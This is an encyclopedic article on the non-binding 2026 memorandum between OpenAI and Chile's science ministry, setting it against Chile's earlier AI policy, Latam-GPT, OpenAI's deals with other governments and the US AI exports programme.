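# OpenAI for Chile: the 2026 agreement between OpenAI and Chile's government

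## Chile's AI policy before the agreement, 2021 to November 2026

OpenAI for Chile is a partnership between the government of Chile and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed its memorandum of understanding in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. OpenAI published its announcement the next day. The two sides intend to try out AI tools in public administration, train civil servants to use them and help Chilean startups build applications. The partnership is part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of agreements with national governments.

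A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do together, usually without binding them to pay or deliver. If a company broke a contract to train officials, a ministry could withhold payment or sue, but it usually could not if the company had only stated that intention in a memorandum. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Chilean document as a non-binding pact and reports that the two sides will settle later what each of them provides. According to *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (Grupo de Diarios América, 2026), a reprint from the Santiago newspaper El Mercurio, the three-page text contains no commitment to invest or to buy a minimum amount, and any purchase of services needs a separate agreement. *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (El Mostrador,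 2026) reports that the first stage is free, but that public bodies will have to pay for any specific projects they go on to develop.

### The ministry that signed and the body that reviews it

The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) mainly funds research. Its *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the account of its work that the outgoing team left in March 2026, describes it as the main state body responsible for financing the national science and technology system. The ministry also coordinates AI policy across government by convening other ministries, writing guidance for them and tracking what they have promised to do.

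The science ministry can coordinate AI policy across the government but cannot direct other ministries. Digital government belongs to a secretariat inside the finance ministry, ChileCompra runs the state's purchasing system, and the health and education ministries have their own services and budgets. A science minister can recommend a chatbot to a hospital service but cannot order the service to adopt it or pay for it out of the health budget. The ministry built a network of AI contact points covering 18 ministries and services, but the network depended partly on informal arrangements, and the outgoing team advised its successors to formalise it so that it would outlast a change of government. The OpenAI memorandum mentions opportunities in health, education, research, public services and economic development, but most of the parts of the Chilean state where OpenAI's tools might be useful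 are outside the authority of the minister who signed it.

The Comptroller General (Contraloría General de la República) is the autonomous body that reviews the legality of the Chilean administration's acts, audits public spending, and checks many government decrees before they take effect. Unlike a court, which usually waits for somebody to bring a case, it can write to a ministry and demand documents, and it did so within days of the signing.

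### The National AI Policy of 2021

Chile had been working on AI policy for seven years before its agreement with OpenAI. President Sebastián Piñera ordered a national strategy in August 2019, according to the science ministry's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). The ministry planned to launch it in April 2020, but mass protests and then the pandemic delayed it. According to the OECD's policy database (2025), the delay made a broad consultation possible. During 2020 the ministry convened 69 regional discussion groups and citizens organised another 70, according to the official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2021). More than 1,300 people took part over the two years of drafting.

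Andrés Couve, then science minister, presented the finished policy at an observatory in Santiago in October 2021, along with an action plan that, according to Radio Antillanca, contained 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives. The policy covers a ten-year period and has three parts. The first covers talent, technological infrastructure and data, which MinCiencia's *Plan de Acción* groups as enabling factors. The second covers the development and adoption of AI. The third covers ethics, law and social effects, with separate headings for work, consumer relations, intellectual property, cybersecurity and gender.

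When Gabriel Boric's government took over in March 2022, its science ministry, MinCiencia, found the policy's direction sound but its practical guidance thin. The ministry later wrote that the state had no common guidelines for using AI in public services, and that agencies buying or piloting AI systems had no reference for which ethical and technical standards to demand. In the ministry's view, this put officials at a disadvantage with suppliers, who knew much more about the products. There was also no national baseline of how well public bodies managed their data or how much their staff understood about AI.

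An outgoing ministry has an obvious interest in describing its inheritance as poor. But the complaint about resources has support from outside the ministry. Duran (2025), who heads Chile's national AI centre, wrote in a case study on AI for science that the country lacked funding, infrastructure and skills, that it had set no national priorities in that field, and that universities may have been working in isolation from one another. (He too would benefit from more public money for AI research.)

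### The update of 2024

Boric's ministry began revising the policy in 2023 with a readiness assessment designed by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Chile was the first Latin American country to apply the method, which examines institutions, data, education, infrastructure and ethics instead of producing a single ranking. More than 300 people took part in six regional workshops and one online national session, and an online public consultation received 600 responses.

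Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, presented the updated policy in May 2024. The new action plan had 177 actions, of which the government promised to complete 100 before Boric left office, and 14 ministries were to report on progress twice a year, according to Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026* (2024). The decree approving the update, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), is dated 11 April 2024, but the gazette did not publish it until 28 January 2025.

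Two of the 177 actions resemble what OpenAI later offered. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024) lists training in the ethical development of AI for different levels of the administration, assigned to the finance ministry, and courses on specific AI applications for small and medium-sized firms, assigned to the economy ministry. Both were in Chile's plan two and a half years before the memorandum, and neither was assigned to the science ministry. Any training OpenAI provides will have to fit in with whatever those two ministries have already done, or duplicate it.

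The ministry also filled part of the gap it had complained about. Its Circular 711 gave public services their first common guidelines on AI, with criteria for transparency, explainability, personal data protection and non-discrimination. In 2025 a council of ministers for AI met for the first time, and a programme for municipalities taught local officials the basics of using AI and its risks. But an AI bill that would have given some of the same principles legal force was still in the Senate when the government changed.

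Technological sovereignty was a much stronger theme in the Boric years than it is in the agreement with OpenAI. In its handover report, the ministry gave three reasons why AI policy mattered and put sovereignty first, ahead of ethics and modernising the state. By sovereignty it meant building Chile's own scientific and computing capacity so that the country would depend less on others and could adapt models to local data, language and circumstances. The ministry cited an OECD figure that more than 90 per cent of advanced AI models come from the United States, China and Europe.

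### CENIA and Latam-GPT

Most of that ambition depended on the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), the research centre that Duran runs. Its researchers helped the ministry carry out the UNESCO assessment and design policy instruments, and in 2023 the centre proposed what became the country's best-known AI project.

Latam-GPT is a large language model, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT, trained on material from Latin America and the Caribbean. Companies train the leading models mostly on English text from other regions, which can make them less reliable on local expressions, legal systems, institutions and school curricula, so CENIA set out to collect text from the region. In April 2025 it signed an agreement with the science ministry and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, to organise the work. By the time of the handover, the collection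 had reached 18 terabytes in Spanish, Portuguese and English, and the project had more than 50 technical partnerships in 15 countries. Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotion agency, counts more than 30 institutions and 60 AI specialists among the participants. It compares the project to SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa, which are also language models built around a region's languages and cultures.

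Other governments joined by memorandum, including Costa Rica in December 2025. Costa Rica's memorandum is useful to compare with OpenAI's because the same Chilean ministry signed both. It shows that a non-binding document can be fairly definite about data and who does what, even when no money is involved. According to El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project*, neither state took on any new financial commitment, the memorandum ran for one year with automatic extension up to four, and each country had 30 days to name a technical counterpart. Chile named CENIA. The two governments also agreed to pool datasets and work out common protocols for the ethical use of information.

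Boric launched the model on 10 February 2026, a month before he left office. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu." The model is open source, so a university or a public agency can run and modify it without buying access from its makers. At the change of government, Chile had a first public release. In the handover report, the ministry still looked forward to a working version focused on public uses and to a lasting framework for regional cooperation.

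Computing power was the weak point. Latin America had less than 2 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity in 2022, according to the ministry's reading of the TOP500 ranking of the fastest machines. CENIA did the initial training on cloud infrastructure. The state had chosen two national supercomputing centres for this kind of work, but neither was operating yet when Boric's team wrote its report.

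Latam-GPT and OpenAI's offer overlap a good deal in purpose. The April 2025 agreement was meant to strengthen the public sector as well as produce a model, and under it, generative AI was expected to help draft policy and deliver state services. Officials could in principle use either product for that. But a project of 60 specialists with borrowed computing power was unlikely to match a frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given time, and Lincolao says she wanted access to frontier models from OpenAI. Latam-GPT's advantage is that it is open, so a public body that builds a service on it can change the company that hosts or maintains the service and keep the model. A service built on a proprietary model gives less room for that and carries more risk of supplier dependence, in which a public body cannot change its technology supplier without high cost or loss of service.

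### AI already at work in the Chilean state

Chilean public bodies were using automated systems long before OpenAI arrived. GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Santiago, keeps the best record of them, a public register sponsored by the science ministry. The register had 50 entries in 2021, 75 in 2022, 101 in 2024 and then 117, a figure the ministry dates to December 2024 in its text and to 2025 in its chart. The entries come from health, public security, economic services and general administration. Public bodies use such systems to assign pensions and social benefits, manage hospital waiting lists, plan inspections and help prevent crime.

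The register covers automated and semi-automated systems of every kind, many of which have little in common with a chatbot. It includes a system only if researchers find it or an agency documents it, so part of the growth probably reflects better searching. It also counts systems rather than users, so it would miss officials who paste letters into ChatGPT, the sort of use that a training programme for civil servants would have to deal with.

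The register shows that the state had used AI in decisions that affect people's rights, and that its ability to check those systems lagged behind. According to the ministry, most public services in 2022 lacked the technical staff to assess bias, data quality or how a model worked. The problem was worst where a private supplier had helped build the system, because the officials responsible could not always see the technical and contractual details. GobLab has since produced a standard transparency form, a tool for measuring bias and a method for assessing an algorithm's impact, and several agencies have used them on real systems. The Social Security Institute, for example, documented and evaluated systems it uses to manage benefits and to alert people who may be entitled to them.

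In December 2025, ChileCompra, the purchasing agency, was preparing a study with academic partners that would include a randomised experiment to find and correct inefficiencies in the public procurement market (Marca Chile, 2025). Such an experiment compares a group that gets a change with a similar group that does not, and it would be a sensible way to test OpenAI's tools too.

### The Kast government and its technology diplomacy

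José Antonio Kast, a conservative, succeeded Boric as president in March 2026, and Lincolao took charge of the science ministry. She had made her career in the United States, where she had several contacts with the technology industry. Cooperativa's *Los vínculos previos entre la ministra Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026) describes the meeting with Altman as the end of a series of official approaches that began in 2026. The memorandum thus took some months to arrange, but it became public during a dispute over dismissals in the ministry and seemed sudden to many people.

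After the signing, Lincolao explained her thinking in a letter to El Mercurio. The letter is the main source for CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026). She wrote that over the previous eight months the ministry had pursued a "scientific and technological diplomacy" that turns relationships into concrete projects for growth. Her examples were the OpenAI memorandum; the Kyoto Vision, which Chile signed alongside 16 countries; and an agreement with ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. She argued that the knowledge economy is changing how countries create wealth, that AI speeds up the change, and that Chile should bet on its abundant talent.

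Boric's ministers talked about AI in terms of rights and regional autonomy as well as productivity, while Lincolao talks mostly about growth and access to the best technology. But there was also continuity between governments. A right-wing government ordered and published the first policy, a left-wing government revised it, and the action plan of 177 measures was still the country's reference when Lincolao went to San Francisco. She added a preference for direct deals between the ministry and foreign companies.

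The ElevenLabs agreement came first, by a few days. Lincolao's ministry signed it in New York, and *Ministerio de Ciencia y Tecnología firma acuerdo* (Olmos, 2026) reported it on 11 November. It provides up to 44 million platform credits, the units in which ElevenLabs measures use of its services, over 12 months, along with technical support for selected companies that want to develop and test new applications. Lincolao says it will give 185 Chilean startups access to the company's technology. The promise is more definite than anything in the OpenAI memorandum because it has a quantity, a period and a number of beneficiaries. Offers of this kind are common. Free credits cost a software company relatively little, and a startup that has built its product around them may well become a paying customer when they run out.

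A few months earlier, in June 2026, the British government signed a similar agreement with ElevenLabs, also without procurement commitments. By September, five of the company's services were on G-Cloud 15, part of a £14 billion framework through which British public bodies buy cloud services, according to Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs lists five services on the UK government's GBP 14B cloud framework*. A listing allows a company to sell its services but doesn't show that anyone has bought them, and ElevenLabs might have applied for one without any agreement. Still, the timing may bear on how a company benefits from signing a memorandum that includes no purchases.

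OpenAI wrote that the partnership builds on Chile's National AI Policy and its action plan, "which support talent development, research and responsible adoption." This description fits talent and adoption, which have been in the policy since 2021, and the 2024 plan specifically includes training for officials. Research fits less well, since the three activities that OpenAI lists for the partnership are adoption in public administration, skills for civil servants and help for startups. OpenAI also does not list the aim that Boric's ministry put first, which was to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

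In her letter, Lincolao denied that the agreement means depending on other people's technology. She said the ministry is working with various partners to strengthen Chile's own capabilities, so that what they develop in Chile stays there. Whether that happens depends on agreements that nobody has yet written. In *OpenAI y las interrogantes que dejó Lincolao para Chile* (El Mostrador, 2026), Rodrigo Ramírez Pino thinks the problem extends beyond one memorandum. In his view, Chile has concentrated on adopting and regulating technology that others create, and needs a national strategy for taking part in its creation. That is a little harsh on the whole period since 2021, given Latam-GPT, but Latam-GPT was one project among 177 actions, most of which other ministries had to carry out.

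## OpenAI's agreements with other governments, 2025 and 2026

When Lincolao signed in San Francisco, OpenAI had been making agreements with governments for almost 21 months. Some were about data centres, and others, like Chile's, were about getting officials, students and small firms to use the company's products. The earlier agreements give a rough idea of what Chile can expect, though they vary widely. OpenAI committed a large sum in Singapore but did not name a sum when it announced its agreements in Britain, South Korea and Argentina.

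### How OpenAI for Countries began

OpenAI was working with Estonia's government before the programme existed. In February 2025 it announced that it would help Estonia give secondary school students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education, starting with 10th and 11th graders by September (OpenAI, 2025).

The company launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, with data centres as the main offering. In January it had announced Stargate, a plan to build very large data centres in the United States, and the new programme was meant to extend it to other countries. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, strengthen the security of its models and raise national funds for startups. Partner countries would in turn invest in the wider Stargate network. OpenAI wanted ten projects in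 a first phase and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

Governments favour domestic data centres because they can keep sensitive data under their own laws. The centres also bring construction work and, governments hope, a technology industry. OpenAI gets computing capacity that somebody else may have paid to build.

An agreement about adoption gives OpenAI users and regular contact with the people who decide what a ministry buys. El Mercurio's article, as reprinted by Grupo de Diarios América, calls the Chilean agreement a way into the state that gives the company a direct relationship with public bodies, universities and startups. OpenAI is fairly open about its commercial interest. When it announced the British agreement, it mentioned that the United Kingdom was one of its top three markets for paid subscribers and developers, and in Singapore its chief revenue officer,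 Denise Dresser, spoke for the company. A government can still benefit from such an agreement if it gets something it would otherwise have had to pay for.

### The United Kingdom, July 2025

Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum that OpenAI announced on 21 July 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), the two sides made non-binding commitments to explore the use of advanced models in government and business, ways of building the infrastructure in Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and closer work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not name a sum or a site for a data centre. It said it intended to expand its London office, which had opened in 2023 and had more than 100 staff.

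The work with the AI Security Institute was to include a new programme for sharing technical information, so that officials across government would know more about what the models can do. None of the three activities that OpenAI lists for Chile is comparable. Chile could benefit from such a programme, because its officials knew much less than their suppliers.

The British government was already using OpenAI's models when Kyle signed. It had built a chatbot that helps thousands of small businesses find official advice on rules and support. Several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant, also used OpenAI's technology, as did Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations. OpenAI wrote that Consult does in minutes what takes officials weeks, but trials of AI tools in the British civil service are better evidence of time savings than a supplier's claim.

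A government can set up tools like these without a memorandum. Britain built its chatbot on OpenAI's API, which lets a programmer's own software send requests to a model. A government that owns the software around a model has a better chance of replacing the model later, so it depends less on its supplier. By contrast, Chile's memorandum mostly covers finished products, such as ChatGPT Edu and the programming tool Codex.

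Either side would find it hard to break the British memorandum, because a promise to explore something requires little more than meetings. The same is true of much of the Chilean text.

### South Korea, October 2025

The Korean announcement of 1 October 2025 followed a meeting at the presidential office in Seoul between President Lee Jae-myung, Altman and the heads of Samsung and SK, two of the country's largest business groups. OpenAI (2025) described several agreements, but only one was with the government. In that memorandum, OpenAI and the Ministry of Science and ICT agreed to evaluate opportunities for AI data centres outside the Seoul metropolitan area, so that other regions would share in the jobs and growth.

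OpenAI also agreed with SK Telecom to explore building a data centre, and with three Samsung companies to assess further capacity. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix planned to make more advanced memory chips, with a target of starting production on 900,000 silicon wafers a month. AI systems need large amounts of such memory, and OpenAI called the chips critical for powering its models.

Korea was in a stronger position than Chile because it had something OpenAI badly needed. Chile can offer a new market and perhaps, later, good sites for data centres, but its memorandum commits nobody to building any there.

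OpenAI did not announce any use of its tools by Korean officials. Samsung and SK were to look into using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, in their own operations. El Mercurio nevertheless lists Korea, along with Britain, among the countries that signed under OpenAI for Countries before Chile. The label evidently covers both a study of sites for data centres and a plan to train civil servants, so the number of countries that have signed is a poor guide to what any of them received.

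### Argentina, October 2025, and the claim to be first in Latin America

Two weeks after the Korean announcement, OpenAI announced what it hoped would be the first Stargate project in Latin America. According to OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025), the company signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy to explore building a large data centre in Argentina. Sur Energy would develop the energy and infrastructure, form a consortium and bring in a cloud infrastructure developer. OpenAI welcomed the "potential opportunity to become an offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees to buy a project's output, in this case computing capacity.

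OpenAI did not promise to build the data centre or pay for it, had not yet promised to use it, and named no sum. The letter recorded only that a developer and a possible customer would look into the project, but the announcement had a grand tone. Altman said President Javier Milei's vision for AI was "unmistakable and strong", and Emiliano Kargieman of Sur Energy called the project a historic opportunity.

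Argentina's government was not a party to the letter. The week before, Milei and members of his cabinet had met in Buenos Aires with an OpenAI delegation led by Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. As part of OpenAI for Countries, the company was also discussing with the government how to spread the use of AI in Argentina, "starting within the government itself". Chile's agreement, signed 13 months later, covers roughly what OpenAI and Argentina were discussing.

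Lincolao says Chile is the first Latin American country to establish "this direct collaboration" (translated from Spanish), according to *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published by Cooperativa. El Mercurio reports the slightly narrower claim that Chile is the first Latin American country to sign under OpenAI for Countries.

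The Argentine letter does not contradict either version of the claim, because a private company signed it and the part that concerned the government was still under discussion. The claim would be false if Milei's government had itself signed an agreement in the following year, but El Mercurio does not name Argentina among the six earlier signatories.

TTT's *Government Confirms Partnership With OpenAI* reports that Dominic Smith, Trinidad and Tobago's minister of public administration and artificial intelligence, announced a partnership with the company and said his country was one of six in the world to join the programme. The country's flag also appears in OpenAI's January 2026 announcement of an education programme, so it was working with OpenAI well before Chile. Trinidad and Tobago is English-speaking and does not usually count as part of Latin America, but development banks and UN bodies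 often treat Latin America and the Caribbean as one region, and Chile was not the first country in that region to work with OpenAI.

### More emphasis on adoption in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries, a programme for schools, universities and workforces. The company argued that the biggest economic gains from a technology come from widespread everyday use as well as invention. It described a widening "capability overhang", a gap between what AI tools can do and what people do with them. The announcement shows the flags of Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and Italy.

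If most people use only a small part of what the tools can do, the remedy is training and wider access. OpenAI sells the tools, which is a reason to be careful with this argument, but it may well be right, and Chile's 2024 action plan had already called for such training.

OpenAI shifted its emphasis from data centres to adoption, though it had pursued adoption agreements from the start, first in Estonia and then in Greece. In September 2025 it launched a partnership with the Greek government, the Onassis Foundation and Endeavor Greece to bring AI tools to secondary schools and support startups (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI still wants data centres. Constantin reports that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's work with countries, has courted Canada for them. But an adoption agreement needs no land, power supply or chips, so OpenAI can offer one to far more governments.

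### Singapore, May 2026

OpenAI for Singapore has the largest financial commitment of the adoption agreements. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 19 May at a technology summit in Singapore, as a partnership with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. They signed a memorandum of understanding, as Chile did, but this one came with more than S$300 million, which the ministry says OpenAI is committing.

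The main part of the agreement is an applied AI lab, OpenAI's first outside the United States. Its staff will include what the company calls forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to fit AI models to its problems. The lab will work on public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure, which are among the country's priorities for AI.

OpenAI wrote that it will create more than 200 technical roles in Singapore over the next few years. The ministry wrote instead that the lab will expand a team to more than 200 roles, which would allow OpenAI to count people it already employs there toward the total.

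Neither account breaks down the S$300 million. If all of it went on 200 roles, it would come to S$1.5 million each, or several years' pay for a senior engineer. Much of the commitment could therefore be OpenAI's spending on its own staff, who would help the company win and keep customers. Singapore would still gain, because well-paid engineers would live and pay taxes there, and some would eventually join local firms or start their own.

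The rest of the agreement is closer to Chile's. OpenAI will run a training course for mid-career software engineers and hold workshops for teachers and small businesses. It will also work with the education ministry and the government's technology agency on learning tools, including help with the "mother tongue" languages that Singaporean pupils study alongside English. The ministry expects accelerator programmes to offer startups technical advice and support. The two sides also plan to develop applications that change how citizens deal with public services.

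Singapore's agreement names particular programmes and the ministries or agencies that will run them, so each knows what it has to do. Chile's joint working committee still has to choose its priorities. Singapore also negotiated through the ministry responsible for digital development, while Chile negotiated through its science ministry, which does not have that responsibility.

### The agreements compared

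The table sets the terms at the time of each announcement beside Chile's.

| Country and date | Who signed with OpenAI | Money | Infrastructure | Use in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, July 2025 | The technology secretary | No sum named | Options to explore | Wider use to explore; several tools already running |
| South Korea, October 2025 | The science ministry; Samsung and SK companies separately | No sum named | Possible data centres outside the Seoul area | None announced |
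| Argentina, October 2025 | Sur Energy, a private company | No sum named | Possible large data centre | Under discussion |
| Singapore, May 2026 | The digital development ministry | More than S$300 million from OpenAI | Applied AI lab with more than 200 roles | Public-service applications and tools for schools |
| Chile, November 2026 | The science ministry | No investment or minimum purchase | None committed | Training for officials and possible use of tools |

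The agreements' results are harder to compare than their promises. In Britain, the government tools that OpenAI described were already running before the two sides signed the memorandum, so they did not result from it. The Korean and Argentine documents concerned studies and intentions, which do not benefit citizens until a data centre is built. Singapore's 200 roles are due over "the next few years", so six months is too soon to judge them. None of OpenAI's announcements of the four agreements included a date by which the public could check what the company had delivered. Chile therefore has few examples to copy, which makes it more important to put dates and quantities into its first work plan.

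Chile's terms are closest to Britain's, but without the infrastructure or the work with a safety institute, and they differ greatly from Singapore's. These differences are partly due to what each country can offer OpenAI. Singapore gives it a regional base with rich customers nearby, and Britain was already one of its biggest markets.

### The other signatories

El Mercurio reports that ten countries signed before Chile, but names only Korea, the United Kingdom, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany. The other four presumably include Singapore, since its agreement has the same form of name as Chile's, and may include Greece.

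Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot, according to Constantin. Abu Dhabi signed four deals with OpenAI in November 2026, the same month as Chile, covering areas such as permits and investments. Constantin contrasts the Abu Dhabi deals with Chile's non-binding pact.

### The American SI Exports Program

OpenAI wrote that the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program supports the Chilean partnership, and that OpenAI is an "anchor partner" of the program.

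The program's legal basis is Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which President Donald Trump issued on 23 July 2025. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and does not need a vote in Congress. This one gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program. According to the law firm Steptoe, the department's International Trade Administration launched the American AI Exports Program on the deadline, 21 October 2025.

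"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term the U.S. president adopted for AI in general in 2026. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, whereas the American SI Exports Program covers ordinary commercial products, including office software. Federal agencies have also adopted the new term. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) spells out the abbreviation, and the National AI Center, which handles applications to the program, is now the National SI Center. The program itself is the 2025 AI program under a new name, and it operates under the same executive order.

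The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for joining. Companies form a consortium and offer a "full-stack" package that must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as healthcare or government administration. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, is American. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model.

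In exceptional cases, the department may allow an enterprise from the country a package is aimed at to supply the AI models, provided the package is for that country alone and the department decides that this serves the American national interest. In principle, a Chilean developer could supply the models for a package aimed at Chile, perhaps with a model like Latam-GPT.

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported in March that delays and some confusion had affected the program's rollout. The department accepted proposals from April to June and, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), received 78. On 16 November 2026, the day Lincolao signed with Altman, the department named the first 33 successful consortia, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of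 33 consortia* (2026).

"Anchor partner" is OpenAI's phrase, but the April call for proposals defines an "anchor member" as the American company that leads a consortium, submits its proposal and acts as its single point of contact with the program. OpenAI probably means that it plays this role in one of the consortia. If so, the title describes its position among American exporters and implies no particular duty towards Chile.

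A consortium that the department selects goes on a "menu" that American diplomats present to foreign buyers. It may also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The department does not guarantee a licence or a loan, and it does not promise to argue for any consortium in a particular way.

Few of these benefits are of much use in Chile so far. Export licences matter mainly for advanced chips, and the memorandum does not commit OpenAI to installing any there. Chile has not agreed to buy anything, so there is no purchase for a lender to finance. For now, the program therefore probably supports the Chilean agreement only through diplomatic help. That help could matter more later if an American official recommends OpenAI to a Chilean ministry that is also considering a competitor. The program's next phase, which opened for applications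 on 30 November, would also suit a later contract better, because companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

Qatar's agreement with the Commerce Department, also announced in November 2026, is much more substantial. The US government is a party to it, and it allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American semiconductors.

### The purpose of the program and its critics

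The US government's stated aims in its April call for proposals are to preserve and extend American leadership in AI and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Under the same rules, the case for supporting a package is generally stronger where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern", a category in US defence law aimed chiefly at China. *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) describes the task as expanding the worldwide use of secure American AI.

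The American program aims to make other countries depend less on Chinese AI by selling them American AI. Boric's science ministry had a different aim, technological sovereignty, which meant less dependence on foreign AI of any origin. Lincolao has denied that the agreement means dependence, but the question remains open because the program that supports the agreement exists to increase the use of American suppliers.

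The main criticism in the United States is that the program may add little to what companies already do. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration must treat the program as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. OpenAI's record supports this criticism. It announced its British agreement two days before Trump issued the executive order, and it reached its Greek, Korean and Argentine agreements before the Commerce Department launched the program. American diplomats may have helped with the Chilean agreement, but OpenAI had already shown that it could reach such agreements without them.

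ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, raised the opposite worry in *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025). It noted that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others were already winning business abroad, and urged the department not to make every foreign partnership go through the program. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the centre the "primary national gateway" for these exports, which does not ease that worry. The April rules do allow the department to support companies outside the program, and a company does not need a designation to sign a memorandum.

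Foreign buyers may also have reservations. IFP, an American think tank, points out that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing to keep their technological freedom. Chile is in a similar position, since China is its largest trading partner and an American company is now offering to train its officials. The program's rules leave little room for hedging within a package, because a consortium may not use a subcontractor or local partner with majority ownership from a country of concern. A Chilean agency that wanted to combine OpenAI's models with a Chinese-owned firm's services would have to do so outside the program.

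## The memorandum signed on 16 November 2026

Lincolao and Altman signed the memorandum in San Francisco on Monday, 16 November, on the sidelines of Silicon Valley & The World, a conference held by the American news company Semafor. Lincolao had been in the United States since the week before and announced the agreement from there the same day, according to GDA's *En medio de la crisis en Ciencia, Lincolao anuncia acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026), which reprints an article from El Mercurio. OpenAI made its own announcement on 17 November and gave that day as the launch date.

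Lincolao says Chile's foreign ministry reviewed and authorised the document. The ministry can judge how an agreement fits the country's foreign relations, but it does not run digital services or buy hospital software, so its approval is weak evidence that OpenAI's tools will suit the public bodies that may use them.

### The text and its terms

El Mercurio obtained the three-page memorandum and quoted from it, so its article, reprinted by Grupo de Diarios América, is the best guide to the wording. The memorandum's stated purpose is to help Chile rethink how its government works and delivers services by adopting AI safely and responsibly. Its four objectives are to improve public services, train officials to use AI effectively and responsibly, explore ways of supporting the science ministry's technological infrastructure, and back Chilean startups and innovation in AI.

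CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo para capacitar a funcionarios* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the partnership will run. *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026), from the public broadcaster's news service 24 Horas, gives the same lines of work and measures of success, so both articles probably relied on a statement from the ministry. El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) and the headline of BioBioChile's *Este es el acuerdo entre Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026) both report that the agreement includes confidentiality. El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026) describes the plans for the ministry's own administration.

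The table separates what the two sides have agreed from what they will only explore or settle later.

| Term | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly meetings of OpenAI and the ministry | Agreed | Grupo de Diarios América; CNN Chile |
| Confidentiality | Agreed | El Mostrador; BioBioChile |
| Practical training for officials | To develop; contents optional | CNN Chile |
| Help for startups | To encourage | CNN Chile |
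| AI in the ministry's administrative processes | To explore | CNN Chile; El Español |
| Use of named OpenAI products | To explore | Grupo de Diarios América |
| Support for the ministry's technological infrastructure | To explore | Grupo de Diarios América |
| Investment, minimum purchases, infrastructure in Chile | No commitment | Grupo de Diarios América |
| Price | First stage free; specific projects paid | El Mostrador |
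| Use cases, resources and conditions of access | Left to later agreements | CNN Chile |
| Data processing and information security | Left to future contracts | Grupo de Diarios América |

A committee could meet twelve times in a year, adopt no tools, and still comply with these terms. This is not necessarily a fault, because a ministry has good reason not to promise to use a product it has not tried.

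Lincolao told reporters that Chile would pioneer a Latin American technology hub, with progress in science, training for technology jobs, many of them remote, and solutions to problems in health and public services. The four objectives include neither a regional hub nor remote jobs. 24 Horas reported that she also called Chileans "creators of sovereign technology" (translated from Spanish). A Chilean company could own an application it builds on OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI would still own the model.

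### The three lines of work

According to CNN Chile, the administrative part of the memorandum covers the science ministry's own processes. This is narrower than the use of AI in "public administration" mentioned in OpenAI's announcement. The ministry may ask OpenAI for advice, training and help introducing new models.

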